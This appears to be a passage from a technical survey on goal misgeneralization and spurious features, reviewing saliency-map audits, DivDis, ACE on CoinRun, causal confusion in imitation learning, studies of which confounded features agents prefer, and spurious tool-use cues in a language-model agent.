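If researchers plant a signal in the training data, they know what a correct map should highlight. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on networks that classified X-rays and photos of dogs. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to other images. They counted the network as reliant if the tag changed its answer to the tagged class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if the tag did so less than 10% of the time.

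They compared the maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. The table shows results for ordinary gradient maps and for guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass through the network.

| Task | Kind of map | Reliant network's map compared with the tag alone | Normal network's map compared with the tag alone | Both networks' maps of untagged images compared |
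|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Bone age | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Knee arthritis | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Knee arthritis | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Dog breed | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dog breed | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The first two columns of figures show how serious false alarms can be. Normal networks ignored the tag when classifying an image, but their maps often highlighted it almost as strongly as reliant networks' maps did. For gradient maps of dog images, the normal network's maps resembled the tag more than the reliant network's did.

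The last column concerns a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at untagged images. High similarity means the user gets little warning from the maps. The gradient maps of the two networks were fairly different, but a user would need to know how much the maps of two normal networks differ before treating this as a sign of trouble. When the planted signal was a blurred background, the maps did not reliably reveal it, even to someone who knew what to look for.

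Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with saliency maps. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model, whether or not they knew it might rely on such a signal. The only median below 3 was a 2, from people who knew about possible signals and used a different tool, which measures how much the model depends on a concept the user supplies.

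#### Information that people don't see

The maps may contain information that people fail to notice. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this by training a second network to read the maps. For each planted signal, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the map-reading network on maps from 70 classifiers of each kind, then tested whether it could tell, from a single map, if one of the remaining 60 classifiers relied on the signal.

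On images of simple shapes, the reader was right 80% of the time for a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise across the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It also succeeded on images that didn't contain the signal, with an accuracy of 84% to 90% when they belonged to the class that the signal had accompanied in training. The planted signal had evidently changed how the classifiers responded to ordinary images, often in ways people can't see.

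Cardozo and colleagues also criticize the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues. In an artificial test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known signal, while perfect maps scored 1.0. The similarity figures in the table are therefore more useful for comparing networks than as absolute scores.

The map reader's success doesn't yet give auditors a practical method. The researchers trained it on 140 classifiers whose reliance on a signal they already knew, so they had to choose the signal first. An auditor usually has only one agent. Someone who could train many agents with and without a particular confound would already know which feature to test, and could test it directly by changing the environment.

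### From a map to a candidate feature

An auditor can use maps to find candidate features that nobody had thought of, such as the score display in Amidar, which a human player has no reason to use when choosing moves. Maps can also help an auditor find problems in the environment. When Greydanus and colleagues mapped partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, the maps highlighted corridors but not the ghosts that the agents needed to avoid. The researchers therefore checked the rewards and found that the agents received no penalty when a ghost caught them.

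For each object the saliency map highlights, the auditor should write down how the agent might be using it and what would happen if the object changed. For example, a Pong agent that finds the ball by watching the opponent should start missing when the opponent stands still. The auditor should do this for objects that belong in the task as well as for odd ones. The maps should cover both the policy and the value estimate, and come from many moments of play.

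A feature that the saliency map doesn't highlight should stay on the list of candidates. Another visible feature may play the same role, or the agent may remember the first one from earlier frames. Some candidates, such as "move right", aren't objects in the image. The auditor can test all of these by changing the environment and watching what the agent does.

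## Training models that disagree to expose a second goal

Saliency maps show what one trained agent responds to. Researchers can also train several models on the same data and look for situations where their answers differ. If the models all fit the training data but disagree in other situations, the data allowed more than one rule, and those situations may be distinguishing levels.

### Why different random seeds are not enough

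Researchers usually get several models by training an *ensemble*. They train the same network repeatedly and change only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Disagreement within an ensemble can be informative. In the confounded grid worlds of Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, for example, some training runs learned the false goal and others didn't. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models share an inductive bias and may all have learned the same proxy.

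Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested this on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on matching backgrounds. They removed the exceptions, so every waterbird in the labeled data was on water and every landbird was on land. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it gets wrong most often. An ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Using extra labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, so apparently neither had learned to tell the birds apart. With two classifiers trained to disagree, the better one, picked the same way, scored 82.4%.

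The models in an ensemble can also be too similar because they all use a similar mix of features, rather than the same single feature. In an artificial task with three input features, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained models all relied on the three about equally.

Requesting labels only for examples a model is uncertain about has a similar weakness, because it can miss the examples that could reveal a spurious feature. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned such a feature can be highly confident and wrong about examples where the feature doesn't predict the correct label.

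### How DivDis works

DivDis, Lee and colleagues' method, uses two datasets. One is the labeled training data, in which the features are confounded. The other is unlabeled data from elsewhere, such as the place where people will use the model, in which the features sometimes separate. The method has four steps:

1. Build a network with several *heads*, which are separate final layers that each make their own prediction. The heads share all the earlier layers.
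2. Train every head to predict the labels in the labeled data.
3. At the same time, penalize each pair of heads for the mutual information between their predictions on the unlabeled data.
4. Find the unlabeled examples where the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The loss for steps 2 and 3 is

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

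Here fᵢ is head i, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The first term is the ordinary prediction error on the labeled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled data, computed with the earlier formula but with natural logarithms.

A head could make this zero by giving the same answer for every unlabeled example, since a constant answer carries no information. The third term discourages this by comparing how often the head gives each answer ŷᵢ with an expected frequency p(y), which the user sets:

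L_reg(fᵢ) = Σ p(ŷᵢ) ln [ p(ŷᵢ) / p(y) ]

If the heads were rewarded simply for giving different answers, one head could use the same feature as another and reverse its answer on the unlabeled data. The mutual information penalty discourages heads from always giving opposite answers as well as from always agreeing, because mutual information is equally high in both cases.

#### An example with a coin and a wall

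Suppose a researcher has pictures from a platform game, some of them labeled by whether the agent has just earned a reward. The pictures labeled as rewarded all show both a coin and a wall, and the other labeled pictures show neither. In the unlabeled pictures, all four combinations of coin and wall are equally common.

If both heads look for the coin, they both predict a reward in half of the unlabeled pictures and no reward in the other half. Their mutual information is

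2 × ½ × ln [ ½ / (½ × ½) ] = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

A *nat* is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. If one head responds to the coin and the other to the wall, each of the four pairs of predictions has a probability of ¼, which equals ½ × ½. Every logarithm is then ln 1 = 0, so the heads share no information.

The labeled pictures also fit two combined rules, which predict a reward if both objects are present or if at least one is. Here is how much information some pairs of rules share:

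| One head predicts a reward for | The other predicts a reward for | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Coin | 0.69 |
| Coin | Both objects | 0.22 |
| Both objects | At least one object | 0.08 |
| Coin | Wall | 0 |

The coin and wall rules are the only pair that shares no information among the rules that fit the labels and depend only on these two objects, so the penalty favors heads that each use one feature. A person can then choose between the heads by labeling a single picture of a coin without a wall.

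This works well because the two features are independent in the unlabeled pictures. If the coin and wall matched in 90% of them, a coin head and a wall head would share 0.37 nats of mutual information, and one head could reduce the penalty further by responding to something else. If they always matched, the two heads would make identical predictions and share 0.69 nats, as two coin heads would.

### What DivDis found

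Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions from several other datasets. The table compares standard training of one model with DivDis, which used two heads, unlabeled data in which the features did not always occur together, and 16 extra labels to choose a head.

| What the model should predict | Confounded feature | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
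| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Slightly open mouth | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| Rated as attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |

Random guessing would score 33% on the sentence task and 50% on the others. The middle four tasks use photos of celebrities. DivDis did worse than standard training on wavy hair, where standard training already worked fairly well. This suggests that forcing heads to disagree can hurt performance when the model wasn't relying much on the proxy.

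DivDis used information that standard training lacked, so Lee and colleagues also gave two other methods labeled examples from the new distribution. On Waterbirds and one of the celebrity tasks, DivDis with 4 of these examples did better than both other methods with 128.

They also tried choosing a head without new labels. Each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photo of a car or truck, and in the labeled data the digit always matched the vehicle. Both heads gave the same answer on a labeled picture, but a saliency map showed that one depended on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knew the vehicle mattered could choose the right head from that picture alone. This was an easy case for a saliency map because the features were in separate parts of the image.

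A harder task had four confounded features, arranged in a two-by-two grid: handwritten digits, house numbers, pictures of clothing, and small photographs. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4% for the digits, 75.1% for the house numbers, 66.1% for the clothing, and 53.4% for the photographs. Guessing would give 50%, so the heads barely used the photographs, although these predicted the training labels perfectly. An auditor who looked only at what the heads had learned would have missed this feature. Two heads did worse than four on every feature, which is a problem for auditors because they usually don't know how many features are confounded.

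The chest drains described earlier provided a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues trained two heads to detect collapsed lungs, using unlabeled X-rays, half of which showed a drain. For patients without a drain, the AUC rose from 0.717 with standard training to 0.737. The improvement is small, and someone had to know about the drains to assemble that balanced set, whereas in a real audit nobody might have noticed them.

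*Agree to Disagree* (2022), which appeared around the same time as DivDis, also trains models to differ on unlabeled data. The aim is to spread the models across the possible solutions so that at least one is close to the right one. It trains the models one after another, while DivDis trains all its heads together, using about twice the computation of an ordinary training step.

### ACE on CoinRun

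Heads can also predict reward, in which case each head is a hypothesis about what an agent should pursue. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to the game *CoinRun*, where the coin always sits at the end of the level. They used the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) from the company Aligned AI.

ACE started with data from ordinary training levels, including the rewards. An agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right and receiving no reward. ACE recorded the first 50 steps of each level, for at most 2,500 steps in total. The data for each step consisted of the last two images and a gray bar showing the agent's action.

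ACE produced two possible reward functions by comparing the new recordings with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person chose between them by comparing two pictures, each showing a situation that scored highly under one of the functions. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps in levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

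Armstrong and colleagues tested four agents on 50,000 other levels with the coin in random places:

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Picks randomly among rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

An agent that only moved right got more than half of the coins, so the random placements often put the coin in its path. Compared with that agent, the standard agent did 3.63 percentage points better, which Armstrong and colleagues think could simply reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and ACE with the human choice did 16.2 points better. In one level, ACE turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

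This is encouraging evidence that a little unlabeled experience can separate two goals in an agent's reward, but it comes from ACE's own developers. They call the algorithm proprietary in their 2023 paper and don't explain how it turns recordings into reward functions, so outsiders couldn't reproduce the result from the paper.

The comparison also favors ACE, because its agent trained further in levels like the test levels and the standard agent didn't. A fairer comparison would include an agent with the same extra training and "reach the right-hand end" as its reward. Even the best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the overall scores don't separate levels where it died from levels where it ran past the coin.

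### Policies that work with any choice of inputs

Another approach is to train one policy that works with any subset of its input features, then find which subset works best. It comes from *imitation learning*, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of rewards. In the simplest form, *behavioral cloning*, the agent learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw.

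de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so a network can learn to brake when the light is on. It then fails on the road, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrians and other traffic. The researchers call this *causal misidentification*, and later work usually calls it *causal confusion*. In this example the agent fails to drive well, so this isn't goal misgeneralization, but both begin with a feature that the training data fails to separate from the right one.

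One sign of confounding is that an agent performs worse when given more information. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in which one policy received the car's past positions and another didn't. The policy with the history predicted the recorded driving better, but it traveled about half as far and collided nearly twice as often.

#### How the search works

Suppose the observation X consists of n features. A *mask* G has n entries, each 1 to keep a feature or 0 to hide it, so there are 2ⁿ possible masks. De Haan and colleagues train a single network on randomly chosen masks, minimizing

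E_G [ ℓ( f(X ⊙ G, G), A ) ]

Here A is the expert's action, ℓ is the prediction error, and X ⊙ G sets the hidden features to zero. The network also takes G as input, so it can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero. After training, choosing a mask gives a policy that uses only the selected features.

There are two ways to look for the right mask without training the network further. The first is to run the policy with different masks and record the total reward from each episode. The second is to collect situations where the masked policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do in them, and see which masked policies match the expert's answers.

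Running episodes can identify the right features only if the reward depends on which features the policy uses. In imitation learning it often does, because the agent's own mistakes take it into situations that the expert never faced. In CoinRun, a tester would first have to move the coin to make the reward depend on the features used.

#### Experiments

De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They added the agent's previous action to its input, as an extra number in the control tasks and as a digit on the screen in the games. Experts often repeat their last action, so the previous action predicts the next one well. In all five tasks, policies given the previous action either needed many more recordings to match the policies without it or never matched them. In Pong, the policies given the previous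 action predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings but earned less reward when they played.

In MountainCar and Hopper, trying out masks selected the correct features and, after a few dozen episodes, brought performance close to that of a policy without the extra input. GAIL, a competing method, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper. Asking the expert also helped in both tasks, though less. A standard method that repeatedly queries the expert needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

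The search required a short list of features, so the researchers trained a network called a variational autoencoder to compress each Atari screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Trying out masks on these numbers then removed the harm from the added digit in Pong and UpNDown, and much of it in Enduro. To check the result in Pong, the researchers changed the numbers that the search had rejected and reconstructed the screen. The digit changed, while the ball and paddles stayed the same.

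Asking the expert didn't work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to earning reward. For example, a policy could match the expert in nearly every frame and still miss the ball in the few frames that matter.

#### How the cost grows with the number of features

Trying every mask would be impossible because each additional feature doubles the number of masks. Hopper's 14 features give 16,384 masks, Pong's 30 give about a billion, and UpNDown's 50 give about 10¹⁵.

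De Haan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount from a mask's score. They then need to estimate only n weights and a constant, and can keep the features with positive weights. Each episode provides evidence about all the features. But this model can't represent a feature that helps when another feature is visible and hurts when that other feature is hidden.

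The searches also work less well when each feature mixes several things together. When the researchers replaced MountainCar's three inputs with scrambled versions that each combined all three, the result fell from −137 to −145 after a search by episodes and from −140 to −165 after a search by expert queries. Hiding any one of the scrambled inputs also removed information that the agent needed.

#### Later variants

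A more recent version does not use a separate list of features. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied random masks directly to the output of an image-processing network. They call their version Causal-ACT because it extends the robot-learning method ACT. They trained a simulated robot to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other while six irrelevant cubes always sat in the same places, and then removed those six cubes.

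| Method | Success with the extra cubes | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ACT | 89% | 23% |
| Causal-ACT with a random mask | Not reported | 48% |
| Causal-ACT with the mask found by the search | 96% | 82% |

A random mask brought a large part of the improvement, so finding the right features can't explain all of it. With every feature visible, the same network succeeded only 2% of the time, possibly because it had hardly ever trained that way. Varying the number, color and position of the extra cubes during training worked slightly better than the search, with 91% success when all numbers from one to six were equally common. But that requires new demonstrations, and someone has to suspect that the cubes matter.

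The image network produces 153,600 features, so the number of possible masks has about 46,000 digits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't try them all and want a more efficient way to sample them. With so many features, even the chosen mask doesn't give a person a readable list of what the robot uses.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, choose which features to hide without searching through masks. They set the starting conditions of each recording at random, then test which features vary with those conditions and which conditions affect the expert's next few actions. They hide a feature if no starting condition is related to both that feature and the expert's actions. In the car example, the dashboard light at the start of a recording would be unrelated to the randomly chosen traffic, so the method would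 hide it.

Each test examines one pair of variables, so with a fixed number of starting conditions and actions, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of features. The method doesn't need rewards or further advice from the expert. If its assumptions hold and there are enough recordings, it won't hide a feature that the expert uses. Pfrommer and colleagues tried it on two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm to a target. It performed about as well as covering the misleading signal by hand in the pole task, but not in the arm task, probably because the features weren't fully separate. An experimenter must also be able to set the starting conditions independently, because if a coin and a wall always started together, the method would keep both.

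### What the disagreement depends on

These methods need data in which the confounded features don't always occur together. DivDis gets this from the unlabeled set, ACE from the 50 new levels, and masked policies from the episodes that show which mask works. For the related problem of learning from several labeled environments, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that even unlimited data may not identify the right features if the environments don't vary the spurious feature in distinguishable ways. This suggests that a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

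Unlabeled data is attractive mainly because an auditor doesn't have to know which features will separate. Recordings from real use may separate features in ways nobody planned. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) presents a way to train disagreeing models without an additional unlabeled set. That would save work, but an auditor would still need to check that the models had separated the features of interest.

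Training models to disagree can also make them differ only on noise, because the penalty rewards any difference that leaves the training predictions intact, whether or not it corresponds to a feature that an agent would learn. The weak results for wavy hair and for the photographs in the grid show that extra heads don't reliably find the other meaningful rule. An auditor can repeat the training with several seeds to see whether the same disagreement returns. The auditor can also remove the suspected confound from the data and run the method again, since a disagreement that persists must have a different cause.

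Someone also has to work out which feature each model uses, because the models produce predictions or rewards, not names such as "coin" and "wall". The person who compared ACE's two pictures could see that one showed the coin, but a picture of the right-hand end couldn't show whether the function rewarded the wall or the location. Telling the wall and the location apart would take more pictures, including some with the wall in a different place.

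A correctly named rule may still not be the one the original agent learned. To test it, the auditor can run the original agent in the situations where the new models disagree and compare its behavior with each model's predictions. The auditor should compare actions, because the agent's value estimate can follow a different feature, as it did with the end wall in CoinRun.

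## Which confounded features agents tend to learn

An agent can be more likely to learn one feature as its goal than another, even when both are equally confounded with the intended goal. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a grid of four pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly, but the networks learned the handwritten digits almost completely and barely used the photographs. When the reward doesn't distinguish between two features, which one the agent learns depends on the network, the training algorithm, how the environment looks, and what the model learned earlier.

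### Simpler, more visible or rewarded more often

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favor proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or *denser*, meaning that the agent achieves them more often and so gets more frequent feedback. Their example of density is human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. A third hypothesis is that agents favor whatever is most visible to them.

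The usual argument that agents tend to learn simpler goals is that more versions of a network would pursue them. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post about a discussion at a summer school, suggests that a simpler goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters, so the others can vary without changing the behavior. With three parameters, a goal that fixes one leaves a surface of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, and training is more likely to reach the surface.

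The post proposes experiments but reports none. Its CoinRun example compares "go to the end" with "pick up the coin and go to the end", which makes the intended goal look more complicated than it is. The designers only wanted the agent to get the coin, and it isn't obvious that heading for a coin takes more parameters than heading for the end of a level. One reader replied that the order in which a network learns things might matter more.

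*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) connects goal misgeneralization to a mathematical theory of simplicity. Roughly, the theory gives each solution a cost of

n G + λ log n,

where n is the amount of training data, G is the average reward the solution loses, and λ measures its complexity. The solution with the lowest cost wins. If two solutions lose equally little reward, the simpler one wins however long training lasts. If the simpler one loses more, the complex one overtakes it once n / log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in G. Halving the reward that a proxy loses therefore doubles the n / log n needed to abandon it. This fits the earlier maze experiments, in which agents that rarely saw distinguishing levels gave up the proxy only after much longer training. However, the theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner,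 and its application to ordinary training is an analogy.

Most direct tests of simplicity come from image classifiers. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) trained networks on images that could be classified by either a low-level cue or a more abstract symbol. The networks favored the low-level cue, but they also used the symbols when some of the low-level patterns were false. When trained on one cue at a time, the networks took by far the longest to learn the symbols, so learning speed may explain the preference. An auditor can measure learning speed the same way, by training on each candidate feature alone.

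*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) describes a similar test with simple drawn shapes. Color, scale, shape and orientation predicted the label equally well, but three kinds of network relied far more on color than on the other features, and two of them used color alone. When the researchers left color out, the networks relied on scale instead. So if an auditor removes one confound and others remain, the agent will probably learn one of those.

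Some evidence from reinforcement learning supports the visibility hypothesis. In the Cheese on a Dish experiment described earlier, adding copies of the dish to the agent's input made it much more likely to pursue the dish, even though the rewards stayed the same. The density hypothesis has the least evidence. No published experiment appears to have varied how often an agent achieves a proxy while keeping the proxy's simplicity and visibility the same. Keys and Chests doesn't isolate density, because agents needed a key for every chest they opened.

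### What 298 maze agents preferred

To study which features agents prefer, Brown and Young used the task mentioned earlier, in which an agent learns to reach an object of one color and shape. The mazes were small and random, and the object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue.

The researchers first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of color and shape. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced 96 more. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that also contained a worthless object, making 298 in all. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair. The objects included green ones and two new shapes, none of which had been a goal.

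Nothing in training required an agent to rank these objects consistently. To see whether the agents did, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system from chess:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B) / 400))

If object A scores 400 points higher than object B, the agent chooses A ten times as often as B. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. They could not have done so if the agents' preferences often ran in circles, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. The agents also typically did not pursue most of the objects.

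Shape usually affected the choices more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The agent trained on a red cross had a stronger preference for crosses than for red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond had a stronger preference for red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Color and shape were perfectly confounded in both cases, so the difference came from how strongly the network responded to each shape.

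#### How earlier goals persist and block later ones

The preferences also depended on earlier training. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds, even though the second stage rewarded neither feature. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same persistence.

Earlier goals could also block new ones. One agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross. It became more attached to red, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. An agent that already goes to red objects will reach red crosses too, so it learns little about their shape from the reward. Psychologists have observed similar blocking in animals that learn to associate signals with food.

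Brown and Young built a model of this process, which they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of each real network with ten hidden numbers and simulates training by adjusting them to increase the reward. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its color and shape. If training on an object g runs to completion with no other object in the maze, the value of any feature or object x changes to

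v_new(x) = v(x) + [1/τ − v(g)] × K(x, g) / K(g, g).

Here K(x, g) measures how much training on g carries over to x. The constant 1/τ is the value at which training stops. The researchers estimated it at about 1.43, which in the model corresponds to reaching the goal about 81% of the time. The bracket explains blocking, because an agent that already values g has little left to learn.

K(x, x) is the strength of a feature. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. This is why agents favor red over the diamond shape but favor the cross over red. The next table applies the formula using Brown and Young's fitted numbers, starting from values of zero.

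| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond shape | Value of cross shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The cross shape ends up with a value of 0.97 when the agent trains only on the red cross, but only 0.36 when it trains on the red diamond first. The diamond shape keeps nearly all its value during the second stage, when the agent trains on the cross. An auditor who examined only that stage would see a red cross in every maze and have no reason to list the diamond shape as a candidate feature.

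The researchers then tested how well the model predicts the choices of agents it wasn't fitted to. The error in this table is the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is 0 for perfect predictions.

| Model | Held-out training sequences | Two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents | Agents trained with a worthless object, after fitting to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
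| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Gives every outcome the same chance | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The model's error was roughly half that of uniform guessing, even for two-stage agents when it had been fitted only to one-stage agents. Leaving out the first stage made the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages made little difference overall. Order effects were strong mainly when the two goals shared a feature, so they account for only a small part of the variation across agents.

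An auditor can't assume the fitted strengths apply in another environment. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one game, and trained each agent with a single random seed. Their model also assumes that the values of color and shape add together. The auditor would need to train and test enough agents in the new environment to estimate the strengths again.

### The yellow gem and the red line

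An earlier maze experiment produced the opposite ranking, with the agent apparently preferring color to shape. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random so that the agent could not rely on its position. They then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

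Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it, which left only a few pixels for each object in large mazes. The line disappeared in about half of the levels and the gem in about a fifth. If the two disappeared independently, only the gem was visible in about 40% of levels, so the 89% is weak evidence of a preference for color.

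The researchers therefore built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line instead.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of this to how computers store color. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red or green grid and earn the same reward. An agent that learned to use the red grid can detect a yellow gem but has trouble detecting a green line, which doesn't appear in that grid at all on a plain black background. The agent may therefore choose the yellow gem because it can detect it, rather than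 because it prefers yellow to line shapes.

To check this, they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. An agent's choice between these lines explained 56% of the variation in how often it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the choice of grid is only part of the explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape.

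Two further results don't fit a simple preference for color. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the line. These agents again split roughly evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one of these both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

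### Why the rankings disagree

Several differences could explain why agents usually chose by shape in Brown and Young's mazes but by color in the original gem-and-line test. Brown and Young drew each object in a 16-by-16-pixel square, large enough to show its shape, while the gem and line were often only a few pixels in size. The experiments also used different networks, shapes and colors. Size can't be the only cause, because most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line in the smaller maze, where both shapes were visible. Nobody has changed these properties one at a time to find out which reverses the preference.

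Image classifiers also give conflicting rankings. With the drawn shapes described above, color ranked first by a wide margin, but Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on a large collection of photographs grouped objects by shape rather than color. The strength of this preference varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed, although they classified photographs almost equally well. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) points out that findings of a shape preference may result from comparing shape only with color, since later researchers have argued that networks rely on local texture.

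A general ranking such as "shape over color" is therefore unreliable for predicting what a particular agent has learned. Such rankings can still provide rough prior odds for choosing tests if the network and images resemble those in the experiment. An auditor can get better evidence by training several agents with different seeds in the actual environment, then giving them a choice between the candidate features.

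### False cues for using a tool

Language-model agents can also learn a confounded cue from text, and whether they do depends on more than how often it appears. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 500 factual questions and 500 math questions. The model could search the web, which helps with the factual questions, or run Python code, which helps with the math. In each training run, they added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions. They then tested the agent on math questions with and without the cue.

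| Cue in the factual training questions | Increase in searches on DeepMath questions (percentage points) | Increase in searches on GSM8K questions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A label like an entry in a web index | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| A tag that reads "reference" | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| An instruction to put the answer inside tags | 21.7 | 9.5 |

The math training questions came from DeepMath. On GSM8K, a separate set of school math problems, the web-index label raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. Agents that had trained without a cue changed their search rate by less than 2 percentage points when one appeared.

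The researchers also tried the reverse, adding programming cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the math questions. These cues were just as closely confounded with the type of question, but they led to little or no extra use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to *task competence*, arguing that a cue can become a shortcut to a tool only if the agent has learned to use that tool well. During training, the model's accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, but its accuracy on math stayed between 45% and 50%.

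The cue's meaning was another possible explanation, so the researchers swapped the cues. Programming cues paired with the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, far less than the search-related cues had. Search-related cues paired with the math questions had no clear effect on needless use of Python. A shortcut therefore formed most readily when the agent had learned to use the tool and the cue's meaning matched that tool.

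The evidence that competence matters is weaker than the evidence that meaning matters, because the experiment had only two tools: web search, which the agent learned to use well, and Python, which it didn't. The tools also differ in other ways that might matter. A clearer test would train the model on math for longer, until it improved, then check whether the programming cues began to trigger Python.

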